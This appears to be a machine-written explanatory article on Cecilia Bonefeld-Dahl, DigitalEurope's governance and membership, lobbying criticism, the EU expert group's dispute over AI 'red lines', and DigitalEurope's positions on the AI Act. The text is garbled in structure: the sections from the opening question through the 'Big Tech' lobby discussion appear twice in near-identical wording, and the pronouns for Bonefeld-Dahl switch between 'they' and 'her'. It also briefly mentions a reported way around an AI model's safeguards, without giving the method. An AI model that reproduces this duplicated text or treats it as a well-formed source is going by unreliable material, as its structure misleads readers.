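# Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl: leadership of DigitalEurope and public advocacy on AI

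## Who is Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, and whom does DigitalEurope represent?

Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl is a Danish business executive who has led DigitalEurope as Director-General since 2017. DigitalEurope is a Brussels trade association for digital industries and industries adopting digital technology. It represents its members, which are companies and national trade associations, before the institutions of the European Union (EU). Much of that work now concerns the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Bonefeld-Dahl also sat on the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission from 2018 to 2020.

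### Career and advisory seats

Bonefeld-Dahl worked in the technology industry for about twenty years before representing it full time. They held international posts at IBM and Oracle, worked with smaller firms, and built up business in Europe and China. They also founded GlobeIT, a cloud provider that installs business software from the German company SAP, and were running it when the DigitalEurope post in Brussels became available.

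At the same time, Bonefeld-Dahl served on the board of ITB, the Danish association for information and communications technology, for five years before becoming its chair in 2013. ITB's membership then grew by half, and a merger in early 2017 added another 60 members, according to DIGITALEUROPE (2017), which announced Bonefeld-Dahl's appointment as Director-General on 1 March of that year. Bonefeld-Dahl succeeded John Higgins, having already served on DigitalEurope's Executive Board and on its Digital Advisory Council, through which industry leaders give senior EU politicians a general view of the sector.

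Bonefeld-Dahl has also held a string of advisory seats, some of which have lapsed. The European Commission's *Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl*, an undated biography, has four in the present tense:

- the Commission's Industrial Forum
- its High-Level Forum on European Standardisation
- the group that advises ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on certification
- the board of Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud and data infrastructure

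The same biography describes her seats on NATO's advisory group on emerging and disruptive technologies and on the AI expert group as former ones. It probably dates from 2023, because it mentions a prize from March 2023 and a membership of 45,000 companies, a number that DigitalEurope had passed by January 2024. A speaker's profile from 2026, the Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Cecilie Bonefeld-Dahl*, still describes the Commission forums and the ENISA work in the present tense, but puts the NATO advice in the past. It doesn't mention Gaia-X, so that seat is the least certain of the four.

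### What the Director-General does

DIGITALEUROPE's Director-General works for the association's members, running its office and serving as its main representative to the media and other outsiders. Under the association's *Statutes & By-Laws* (2023), the General Assembly, in which every member has a seat, appoints and dismisses the Director-General on a proposal from the Executive Board. The assembly also elects the Board, which has 12 to 20 members, drawn in equal numbers from companies and national associations. The Board determines policy, the assembly approves it, and the Director-General carries it out. The Director-General also hires and dismisses staff and reports regularly to the President, a Board member whom the assembly elects.

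Positions on a law such as the AI Act usually start lower down, in policy groups to which members send their own staff. Each member has one vote there, and the threshold for agreement is lower than unanimity. Suppose that members cast 100 votes in a group:

- If no more than 10 of them stay opposed, the group has a consensus. The association may record the opposition internally, but the published text does not show it.
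- If between 11 and 33 stay opposed, the group has a "broad majority". The position still goes out, and the dissenters have the right to a printed reservation, which the Director-General approves.
- If more than a third stay opposed, there is no common position. Staff may then write up the conflicting views instead.

Members also commit to maintaining an objection only when a "highly important interest" of their own is at stake. A published DigitalEurope position is therefore collective, but readers cannot tell from it whether every member agreed. Some members can publish a position in the association's name if it does not conflict with the general line and the Director-General gives final approval.

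This is why Bonefeld-Dahl's statements carry more weight than one executive's opinion, but they should still be read with some care. The voting rules apply to formal positions. The Director-General largely chooses how to put the case in an interview or at a conference, and her wording may go further than any text the members agreed on. Staff also have a direct stake in being effective, because DIGITALEUROPE's *Memorandum* (2024), a budget paper for members, ties their bonuses to how members rate the association's impact on policy.

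### The members, and how to count them

In 2017, the year Bonefeld-Dahl took over, DIGITALEUROPE (2017) told the EU's telecoms regulators that it had 60 corporate members and 37 national associations. A year later, DIGITALEUROPE's *PSI directive* (2018), a paper on the reuse of public data, gave the numbers as 63 and 39. Corporate membership then grew faster, and by January 2024 the association had 109 companies and 41 national associations (DIGITALEUROPE, 2024). In February 2026 it had 120 and 43. By November 2026 its home page, DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital Simplification Simplify for a stronger Europe*, gave 137 and 45.

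Nearly all of the "more than 56,000 businesses" that Bonefeld-Dahl and the association often cite belong to DigitalEurope only indirectly, through a national body such as Technology Ireland or Germany's ZVEI. Fewer than 140 companies are direct members. A small software firm in Dublin can be one of the 56,000 without ever dealing with the Brussels office. The 2018 paper called the equivalent number then, 35,000, an estimate. The 56,000 figure is a fair measure of reach, since national associations vote on positions, but it doesn't mean that 56,000 firms have endorsed what DigitalEurope publishes.

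On 1 July 2026, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) announced a new Executive Board and said the association was "five times bigger than nine years ago". It is unclear what this measures, since membership had grown much less. According to its *Mission & Values* page, DIGITALEUROPE had 134 corporate members that month, a little over twice the 2017 number, and the number of national associations had grown by about a fifth. The number of businesses it reached had risen by 60% since 2018.

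Income is a more likely measure of the fivefold growth. DIGITALEUROPE's *Memorandum* (2025) gives budgeted income for 2026 as €10.1 million, so a fivefold rise would imply about €2 million in 2017. Staff numbers might also fit, since the association expected to pass 50 permanent employees in 2025, which would mean around ten at the start. The July announcement gives neither a measure nor a starting figure, so the claim remains unconfirmed. Some of the recent rise in income also comes from a change in accounting, because the 2025 budget showed sponsorship after costs, at €150,000, while the 2026 budget shows it before costs, at €900,000.

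### Is it a "Big Tech" lobby?

Two campaign groups that track corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, treat DigitalEurope as part of the lobbying network of the largest American technology companies. More broadly, they accuse the Commission of adopting these companies' key messages when it moved to reopen the AI Act and EU data protection law, as summarised in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. DigitalEurope's membership list offers some support for the groups' view of it. In October 2018 the list included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, together with Airbus, Bosch, Siemens and many makers of printers and cameras. It did not include Facebook (now Meta), which critics name along with the first four.

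In a February 2026 reply, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called the description incorrect and said large technology companies are "a small part of a broad membership base" that includes manufacturing, healthcare and energy. It added that it follows a strict "one member, one vote" rule and that all corporate members pay the same fee.

The reply is largely right about formal power. Five companies out of 120 would hold about 4% of the corporate votes. The General Assembly gives equal weight to two constituencies, the companies and the national associations, and an ordinary decision needs two-thirds of the votes in each. "One member, one vote" is a simplification for the associations, because each country has three votes, which its associations share. The Board elected in 2026 also fits the association's account. Its ten company seats belong to Schneider Electric, Capgemini, Netcompany, Cisco, Nokia, SAP,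 Philips, Siemens, Ericsson and Schwarz Digits, of which only Cisco is American. But Google had a representative on the Board until June 2025, when DIGITALEUROPE (2025) thanked the departing members.

Members with equal votes and equal fees can still differ in influence. Each may send "any reasonable number" of staff to a policy group, so a company with a large Brussels office can do far more of the drafting than one with a single lobbyist. DigitalEurope also receives sponsorship on top of the membership fee, which is about €55,000 for a full corporate member, and its statutes let members agree to share further costs. The corporate and national-association constituencies overlap, because a company that joins must also belong, or be about to belong, to a national association in a country where it has major operations. The same multinational can therefore have a voice in how both constituencies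 vote.

DigitalEurope describes itself somewhat differently depending on the audience. The US Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026), a disclosure that DigitalEurope's Washington lobbyist signed a month before the February reply, describes it as an association "representing leading US and EU technology companies". That description is compatible with a broad membership, but its emphasis is quite different.

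I think "Big Tech lobby" poorly describes who controls DigitalEurope, but the voting rules are weak evidence of whether its positions suit Big Tech. A proposal to loosen the AI Act can help both a machinery maker and Microsoft, so finding out whether it does requires examining the proposal itself. I would read this kind of evidence the same way for most large trade bodies.

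## Who is Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, and whom does DigitalEurope represent?

Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl is a Danish business executive who has been Director-General of DigitalEurope since 2017. DigitalEurope is the Brussels trade association of digital and digitalising industries, and it represents its member companies and national trade associations before the institutions of the European Union. Much of that work now concerns the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Bonefeld-Dahl also sat on the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission, the EU's executive, from 2018 to 2020.

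### Career and advisory seats

Bonefeld-Dahl spent about 20 years in the technology industry before representing it full time. They held international posts at IBM and Oracle, worked with smaller firms, and built up business in Europe and China. They also founded GlobeIT, a cloud provider that installs business software from the German company SAP, and were running it when the Brussels post became available.

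Bonefeld-Dahl also worked in industry associations, becoming chair of ITB, the Danish association for information and communications technology, in 2013 after five years on its board. ITB's membership then grew by half, and a merger in early 2017 added 60 more members, according to DIGITALEUROPE (2017). The same document announced Bonefeld-Dahl's appointment as Director-General on 1 March of that year, succeeding John Higgins. Bonefeld-Dahl had already served on DigitalEurope's Executive Board and on its Digital Advisory Council, through which industry leaders give senior EU politicians a general view of the sector.

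Bonefeld-Dahl has also held a string of advisory seats, some of which have lapsed. The European Commission's *Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl*, an undated biography, has four in the present tense:

- the Commission's Industrial Forum
- its High-Level Forum on European Standardisation
- the group that advises ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on certification
- the board of Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud and data infrastructure

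The same biography describes her seats on NATO's advisory group on emerging and disruptive technologies and on the AI expert group as former ones. It probably dates from 2023, because it mentions a prize from March 2023 and a membership of 45,000 companies, which DigitalEurope had exceeded by January 2024. A 2026 speaker profile from the Copenhagen Democracy Summit, *Cecilie Bonefeld-Dahl*, still describes the Commission forums and the ENISA work in the present tense and the NATO advice in the past tense. It doesn't mention Gaia-X, so that seat is the least certain of the four.

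### What the Director-General does

DIGITALEUROPE's Director-General works for the association's members under rules set out in its *Statutes & By-Laws* (2023). The General Assembly, in which every member has a seat, appoints and dismisses the Director-General on a proposal from the Executive Board. It also elects the Board, which has between 12 and 20 members, drawn in equal numbers from companies and national associations. The Board determines policy, the assembly approves it, and the Director-General carries it out. The Director-General also runs the office, hires and dismisses staff, is the association's main representative to the media and other outsiders, and reports regularly to the President, a Board member elected by the assembly.

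Positions on a law such as the AI Act take shape lower down, in policy groups to which members send their own staff. Each member has one vote there, and agreement does not require unanimity. Suppose that members cast 100 votes in a group:

- If no more than 10 stay opposed, the group has a consensus. The association may record the opposition internally, but the published text does not show it.
- If between 11 and 33 stay opposed, the group has a "broad majority". The position still goes out, and the dissenters have the right to a printed reservation, which the Director-General approves.
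- If more than a third stay opposed, there is no common position. Staff may then write up the conflicting views instead.

Members also commit to holding out only where a "highly important interest" of their own is at stake. A published DigitalEurope position is therefore collective, but it does not show whether every member agreed. Part of the membership may also publish a position in the association's name if it does not conflict with the general line and the Director-General gives final approval.

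This is why Bonefeld-Dahl's statements carry more weight than one executive's opinion, and why they should be read with some care. The voting rules apply to formal positions. The Director-General largely chooses how to put the case in an interview or on a conference stage, and may use a vivid phrase that goes further than any text the members agreed on. DIGITALEUROPE's *Memorandum* (2024), a budget paper for members, also ties staff bonuses to how members rate the association's impact on policy, which gives staff a direct stake in being effective.

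### The members, and how to count them

In 2017, when Bonefeld-Dahl took over, the association had 60 corporate members and 37 national associations, according to figures it gave the EU's telecoms regulators (DIGITALEUROPE, 2017). DIGITALEUROPE's *PSI directive* (2018), a paper on the reuse of public data, listed 63 and 39 a year later. Corporate membership then grew faster, and DIGITALEUROPE (2024) listed 109 companies and 41 associations in January 2024. The February 2026 figures were 120 and 43. By November 2026, the association's home page, DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital Simplification Simplify for a stronger Europe*, listed 137 and 45.

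The association's larger number, "more than 56,000 businesses", consists almost entirely of companies that belong to a national body, such as Technology Ireland or Germany's ZVEI, which in turn belongs to DigitalEurope. Fewer than 140 companies are direct members. A small software firm in Dublin can be one of the 56,000 without ever having dealt with the Brussels office. The 2018 paper called the equivalent number at the time, 35,000, an estimate. The 56,000 figure is a fair measure of reach, since the national associations vote, but it doesn't mean that 56,000 firms have endorsed what DigitalEurope publishes.

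When DIGITALEUROPE (2026) announced a new Executive Board on 1 July 2026, it said the association was "five times bigger than nine years ago". The basis for this claim is unclear, because membership had grown by much less. According to its *Mission & Values* page, DIGITALEUROPE had 134 corporate members that month, a little over twice the 2017 number, and the number of national associations had grown by about a fifth. The number of businesses it reached had risen by 60% since 2018.

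The claimed fivefold growth more likely refers to income. DIGITALEUROPE's *Memorandum* (2025) forecasts income of €10.1 million for 2026, so a fivefold rise would imply about €2 million in 2017. Staff numbers might also fit, since the association expected to pass 50 permanent employees in 2025, which would imply around ten at the start. The July announcement gives neither a measure nor a starting figure, so the claim remains unconfirmed. Some of the recent rise in income also comes from a change in accounting. The 2025 budget showed sponsorship after costs, at €150,000, while the 2026 budget shows it before costs, at €900,000.

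### Is it a "Big Tech" lobby?

Two campaign groups that track corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, count DigitalEurope among the lobby organisations of the largest technology companies. According to the summary in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*, they also accuse the Commission of adopting these companies' key messages when it moved to reopen the AI Act and EU data protection law. The membership list gives some support to their description of DigitalEurope. In October 2018 it included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with Airbus, Bosch, Siemens and many makers of printers and cameras. Facebook (now Meta), which critics name alongside the first four, was not on the list.

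In February 2026, the association replied that the description was incorrect (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026). It called large technology companies "a small part of a broad membership base" that includes manufacturing, healthcare and energy. It also said that it follows a strict "one member, one vote" rule and that all corporate members pay the same fee.

The reply is largely right about formal power. Five companies out of 120 would hold about 4% of the corporate votes. In the General Assembly, companies and national associations form two constituencies of equal weight, and an ordinary decision needs two-thirds of the votes in each. "One member, one vote" is a simplification, because each country has three votes, which its associations share. The Board that took office in 2026 also fits the association's account. Its ten company seats belong to Schneider Electric, Capgemini, Netcompany, Cisco, Nokia,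 SAP, Philips, Siemens, Ericsson and Schwarz Digits, of which only Cisco is American. However, Google had a representative on the Board until June 2025, when DIGITALEUROPE (2025) thanked the departing members.

Members with equal votes and equal fees can still differ in influence. A member may send "any reasonable number" of staff to a policy group, so a company with a large Brussels office can do far more of the drafting than one with a single lobbyist. DigitalEurope also receives sponsorship on top of its fees, which are about €55,000 for a full membership, and its statutes let members agree to share further costs. The two constituencies, companies and national associations, partly overlap. A company that joins must also belong, or be about to belong, to a national association in a country where it has major operations, so the same multinational can influence the votes of both.

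DigitalEurope describes itself somewhat differently to different audiences. The US Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026), a disclosure that DigitalEurope's American lobbyist signed a month before the February reply, describes it as an association "representing leading US and EU technology companies". That is compatible with a broad membership, but the emphasis is quite different.

On this evidence, "Big Tech lobby" is a poor description of who controls DigitalEurope, but the voting rules do not show whose interests its positions serve. A proposal to loosen the AI Act can help both a machinery maker and Microsoft, and finding out how much each gains requires examining the proposal.

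Critics also point to lobbying spending, which organisations that lobby the EU declare in its Transparency Register, a public database. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated from these declarations that the digital sector spends €151 million a year, a third more than in 2023, and ranked DigitalEurope among the ten biggest spenders, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels claims report*. DigitalEurope's lobbying budget had risen by €1.25 million over the two years, according to Bursa's *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*. The €10.1 million in the 2026 budget covers everything the association does, including EU-funded projects and events, not just lobbying. Organisations fill in their own figures in the register, and LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026)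 describes it as "riddled with inaccurate data", with some budgets implausibly high and others perhaps too low.

Bonefeld-Dahl responded to the October report by telling The Brussels Times that the association's growth "has been driven by the digitalisation of the European industries". The list of members that joined in 2025 mostly supports this. It includes the tank maker KNDS, Renault and the hearing-aid company Sonova, and none of the five companies that critics usually name, but it also includes JPMorgan and American Express.

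### The AI Act and how an EU law comes about

When DigitalEurope asked its members in 2025 what it should work on, 66 of the 138 that answered put the AI Act among their top priorities. Only the Commission's plan to simplify digital law, which includes changes to the AI Act, drew more votes.

The Act, as the EU passed it in 2024, sets duties according to a system's purpose. It bans some uses, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Below these, a system can be classed as high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check under EU law, such as a medical device or a lift, or because it serves one of a list of sensitive purposes, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing. Systems in the next class down have only transparency duties, so a chatbot's users must know that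 they are dealing with a machine. Most other software has no new duties.

Most of the cost to industry comes from the high-risk class. A provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the legal requirements. The provider does this itself for most of the listed purposes, but products such as medical devices often need an outside body. The Act states the requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply, so industry complained when the standards were late, and a seat on a standardisation forum is valuable.

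The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, often called foundation models, because a model that can be adapted to many tasks has no single use to classify. Their developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that the most powerful models, those trained with more than a certain amount of computation, pose "systemic risk". Developers of these models must also test them for safety, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

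An EU law of this kind begins with a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, then each work out their own version. Their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to settle on a single text, which both Parliament and Council must approve. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024.

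Lobbyists can approach a different institution at each stage. Brussels staff can approach the Commission and members of Parliament, but national governments listen more readily to their own industries, so the national associations help DigitalEurope lobby those governments as well as adding to its numbers. In its 2024 budget paper, DigitalEurope credits them with "significant impact" on the Council. The same procedure applies when the EU changes an existing law, as it did with the AI omnibus, the amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the EU adopted in June 2026.

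## What part did Bonefeld-Dahl play in the EU's expert group on AI, and how do they see AI's risks?

Industry helped shape EU policy on AI well before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Bonefeld-Dahl, as head of DigitalEurope, sat on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the expert group). In June 2018 the Commission asked the new group to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and recommendations on policy and investment for governments and EU institutions. Neither document would be binding.

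### The two documents

The group published its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after nine months of work. Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The guidelines define "trustworthy AI" as lawful, ethical and robust. They start from four principles (human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derive seven requirements, such as human oversight, privacy and accountability. The last chapter turns the requirements into an assessment list of questions that developers can ask about their own systems.

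Bonefeld-Dahl's clearest personal contribution was helping to lead the drafting of this list as co-rapporteur. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), a statement released the same day, Bonefeld-Dahl said companies and governments needed "concrete and pragmatic guidance" and praised the plan to let them try the list before the group finalised it. According to Smuha, the group had wanted to test the list on a few cases before releasing the final guidelines, but the deadline was too short, so it proposed a public pilot instead. The pilot ran from June to December 2019, and the group presented the final list in July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

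The policy and investment recommendations followed on 26 June 2019. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines*, an article on the website of the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, that Bonefeld-Dahl and Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC shared responsibility for drafting them. The preliminary talks had already become heated, and DigitalEurope saw little need for stricter laws.

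According to IIEA's *An EU Approach to AI*, a summary by an Irish think tank, the group warned in its published text that "prescriptive regulation" could hold back innovation, but also called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. It also urged the Commission to consider mandatory traceability, audits and advance oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives, which is close to what the AI Act later required of high-risk systems. But Pachl later called the part on regulation "rather watered-down". None of these accounts credits particular passages to Bonefeld-Dahl.

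### How much of the group came from industry?

Published counts of the group's members differ, partly because the membership changed. Klöver and Fanta counted 52 members in 2019, with 23 from companies and three from industry associations, so 26 members, or half, came from business. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also gives 26 from business, but out of 56. In a written answer to the European Parliament, Thierry Breton (2022), then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, said the final group had 50 members, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies.

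The Commission replaced departing members from a reserve list, according to the same answer. The 52 are therefore the members who wrote the guidelines, and the 50 are the members at the end. The 56 may be everyone who ever held a seat, although EUobserver does not explain its total. The two figures of 23 also differ, since the earlier one excludes the associations and the later one apparently includes them. On any of these counts, industry held between 46% and 50% of the seats. It was the largest bloc but had no majority.

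Pachl argued that some companies were represented in more than one way. SAP, for example, had an employee on the group, belonged to DigitalEurope, and had the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, on its supervisory board. Internal documents seen by EUobserver indicate that the Commission initially planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. Breton defended the group's makeup by saying that its task went beyond ethics and needed companies of different sizes and sectors. Smuha adds that companies' practical experience mattered because they were the ones expected to apply the guidelines voluntarily.

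Bonefeld-Dahl called the EU's expert group "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group" in the April 2019 statement. This was fair in terms of nationality, gender and profession, because the original 52 members came from 28 countries, 44% were women, and they included lawyers, engineers and philosophers. It is less convincing in terms of the interests represented, because the group had six members from civil society and more than 20 from industry.

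### The dispute over red lines

Early on, the group asked two members to draft "red lines", uses of AI that would be ruled out. They were Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops, they produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

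Metzinger is the main source for what happened next. After several meetings, Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Industry representatives then issued an ultimatum, which Metzinger recalled to EUobserver as "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving".

In the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published on 18 December, the red lines had become "critical concerns". The draft still covered all four subjects, but noted that the members had not agreed on how far each one was a concern. A red line on citizen scoring would have meant that nobody should build such a system. The draft instead warned that general scoring by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy, "especially" when it is disproportionate, and asked developers to provide a way to opt out of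 scoring in limited areas.

Microsoft, which had no seat in the group but was represented through DigitalEurope, welcomed the change in its public comment on the draft. It said the group was right to present these uses as "concerns" rather than "red lines", according to *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, a Wired article reprinted by the Michael Dukakis Institute. The final guidelines kept the softer wording.

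Metzinger's complaint that the final text contained "no more non-negotiable ethical principles" is slightly overstated. The group wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be balanced against other aims, and that a system should not go ahead in a form for which no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But it left developers to decide when that was the case, whereas a red line would have ruled out a named use in advance. In a commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject.

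### Was Bonefeld-Dahl responsible?

According to the account given to Klöver and Fanta, industry members, above all Bonefeld-Dahl, were keen to play down the risks of AI, and Bonefeld-Dahl made sure that the term "red lines" was removed from the document. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta in 2019 and did not respond to EUobserver in 2022. In the Wired article, however, Bonefeld-Dahl said the group's work had been balanced and not tilted towards industry, and that the aim was "to avoid the risks of misuse of AI" without stopping innovation.

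The specific charge against Bonefeld-Dahl rests only on Pachl's account. Pachl was in a position to know, but also represented the opposing side in the negotiations. Metzinger independently supports the broader claim that industry forced the change, but does not name Bonefeld-Dahl in any of the published accounts, and the only instruction from an individual that Metzinger describes came from the chair. Microsoft's comment shows that at least one large DigitalEurope member liked the result, which is evidence of a motive but not of who did what. Industry was not entirely on one side, since Bergmann had helped draft the red lines.

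Smuha partly defends the process on the grounds that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no faction could impose its views, and that every member signed despite having the right to publish a dissent. But consensus also makes it easier for a faction to keep a sentence out of a text, which was all industry needed to do. The other members would have found it hard to ignore a large bloc's threat to walk away.

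The June 2019 recommendations proposed defining red lines in dialogue with stakeholders, according to *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, an organisation whose founders sat on the group. Bonefeld-Dahl and Pachl shared responsibility for drafting the recommendations. If Bonefeld-Dahl did get the term removed from the first document, it soon returned in this second one. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that also had a seat, welcomed the red lines proposal and the proposed ban on mass scoring, but criticised the document's overall aim of spreading AI as fast as possible.

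The AI Act, as passed in 2024, went further than the guidelines on some of the original proposals:

| Proposed red line | December 2018 draft | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research on autonomous weapons | A critical concern, with support for Parliament's call for a binding position | Does not cover AI used only for military purposes |
| Citizen scoring | A critical concern, with an opt-out where scoring is limited to one area | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm |
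| Identification by facial recognition | A critical concern where neither law nor core values clearly justify it | Bans live use by police in public places, with exceptions, and untargeted scraping of facial images |
| AI in disguise | People should always know whether they are dealing with a machine | Requires disclosure in most cases |

Scoring is the closest match. The Act bans only some uses of facial recognition. Its prohibitions show that a binding EU law could contain red lines, which the industry members had reportedly refused to accept even in a voluntary document.

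### The deleted passage on long-term risks

In a separate dispute, the High-Level Expert Group on AI also removed a passage on what AI might eventually become. Its December draft had listed three possibilities: conscious AI, AI that makes and acts on its own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The last is closest to what people now call superintelligence. The draft argued that such outcomes might be very unlikely but could do very great harm, so it was worth devoting resources to understanding them. A footnote added that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built them in carefully.

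Members argued about this until the last hour of their last meeting before adopting the guidelines. Only a footnote remained in the final version. It stated that some members saw strong AI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence as examples of long-term risks, and that "many others consider this unrealistic".

Bonefeld-Dahl should not be blamed for this cut. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw unless the passage was removed. EUobserver later noted that Floridi's research had funding from Google and Microsoft, but Floridi denied that funders influenced the work. Smuha also recalls that opinions on general AI often did not follow the divisions between industry, academia and civil society. The group did include people who took such risks seriously. Metzinger had helped to write the passage,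 and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, was a member.

### Bonefeld-Dahl's own view of AI risk

In *We need to be more ambitious*, a 2019 interview with the Austrian Science Fund's online magazine scilog, Bonefeld-Dahl was asked whether people were right to feel overrun by AI. Bonefeld-Dahl replied that the name was often misleading and that all the technologies to date were "only tools" to help people with their tasks. Bonefeld-Dahl was more worried that Europe was "not moving fast enough", held back by "unfounded fears", populist policymaking and protectionism. Bonefeld-Dahl accepted that automation would displace some jobs, but expected it to create 58 million more than it displaced and called for large-scale retraining.

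To show that AI was nothing new, Bonefeld-Dahl pointed out in the interview that aircraft had used it for decades in take-off and landing. But the same example could be used to support the AI Act, because aviation authorities certify aircraft systems before they carry passengers, and people's trust in those systems owes a lot to these strict checks.

The interview and the statements on the expert group together suggest that in 2019 Bonefeld-Dahl saw the main dangers as people misusing AI and Europe adopting it too slowly. The words "to date" limit the claim about tools to the systems of that time.

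In July 2026, after concerns about a model from the American AI company Anthropic, Bonefeld-Dahl welcomed "carefulness towards very powerful technologies". The case in the news at the time had begun on 12 June, when the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

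The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them too. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The government kept the option of reimposing the controls.

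Many Europeans instead took the case as a lesson about dependence on American technology. Fortune (2026) reported that Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could cut off overnight. Others disagreed, including Christakis, a professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, who argued that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

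"Very powerful technologies" is a more cautious description than "only tools", although a tool can be powerful. It does not imply support for stricter law, since a company can be careful voluntarily, and Bonefeld-Dahl had opposed specific rules for foundation models while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. These statements contain no mention of catastrophic risk or call to pause AI development, so they do not show Bonefeld-Dahl's position on either.

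## What did Bonefeld-Dahl say as the AI Act was negotiated and then amended?

Bonefeld-Dahl accepted the idea of an AI law from the start but objected mainly to how it would treat software makers, small companies and products that the EU already regulated. Her tone sharpened in late 2023 over foundation models. From 2025, DigitalEurope wanted the EU to reopen the Act.

### The Commission's proposal

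In *Seven questions to ask when looking at the EU's new AI regulation*, published the day before the Commission's proposal in April 2021, Bonefeld-Dahl (2021) asked whether the regulation would cover software. She argued that the EU designed its conformity assessments for physical products, and that a software company with a security flaw to fix could not wait weeks for approval of the update. Her last question was whether a reader with €1 million to invest in an AI start-up would still choose Europe after seeing the regulation.

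Although the proposal did cover software, Bonefeld-Dahl called it "a good baseline" in DIGITALEUROPE's *New AI rules must be streamlined* (2021), released on 21 April, and welcomed its risk-based approach, which the expert group had recommended. DIGITALEUROPE asked for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, and for consistent implementation in place of 27 national processes. It also wanted industry to sit on the new European AI Board "on an equal footing" with public bodies. The final Act requires every member state to provide a sandbox but leaves much of the enforcement to national authorities. The Board consists of government representatives, and industry has seats only on a separate advisory forum.

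In December 2022, as national governments prepared their joint position in the Council, DigitalEurope and its national associations published four recommendations. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint Statement* (2022) supported the Act's aims and again asked for sandboxes. It also asked that companies be free to divide duties among themselves by contract, and that each country have a single contact point, which the Act later provided. Finally, it asked the EU to remove conflicts between the Act and existing EU laws on machinery and medical devices. The Act left many of these conflicts in place, and they became the main dispute of 2026.

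### Should the law regulate uses or models?

ChatGPT came out a few days before the December 2022 statement, and Parliament's committees soon added duties for developers of foundation models to their version of the Act. When the committees voted on 11 May 2023, Bonefeld-Dahl said in DIGITALEUROPE's *Reaction to the AI Act vote in committee* (2023) that "at first glance" the text "strikes a good balance", and that work on the details would continue.

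By October the association was more critical. It made its fullest argument in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act trilogues* (2023), a position paper for the final negotiations, which argued that the law should attach duties to particular uses of AI, whatever the technology. For example, the same language model can draft a birthday poem or rank job applicants, but only the ranking puts someone's livelihood at stake. The association argued that a model's developer cannot foresee every product that others will build or control the decisions they make. It also argued that strict duties on every model, regardless of risk, would burden European companies that were only beginning to develop their own.

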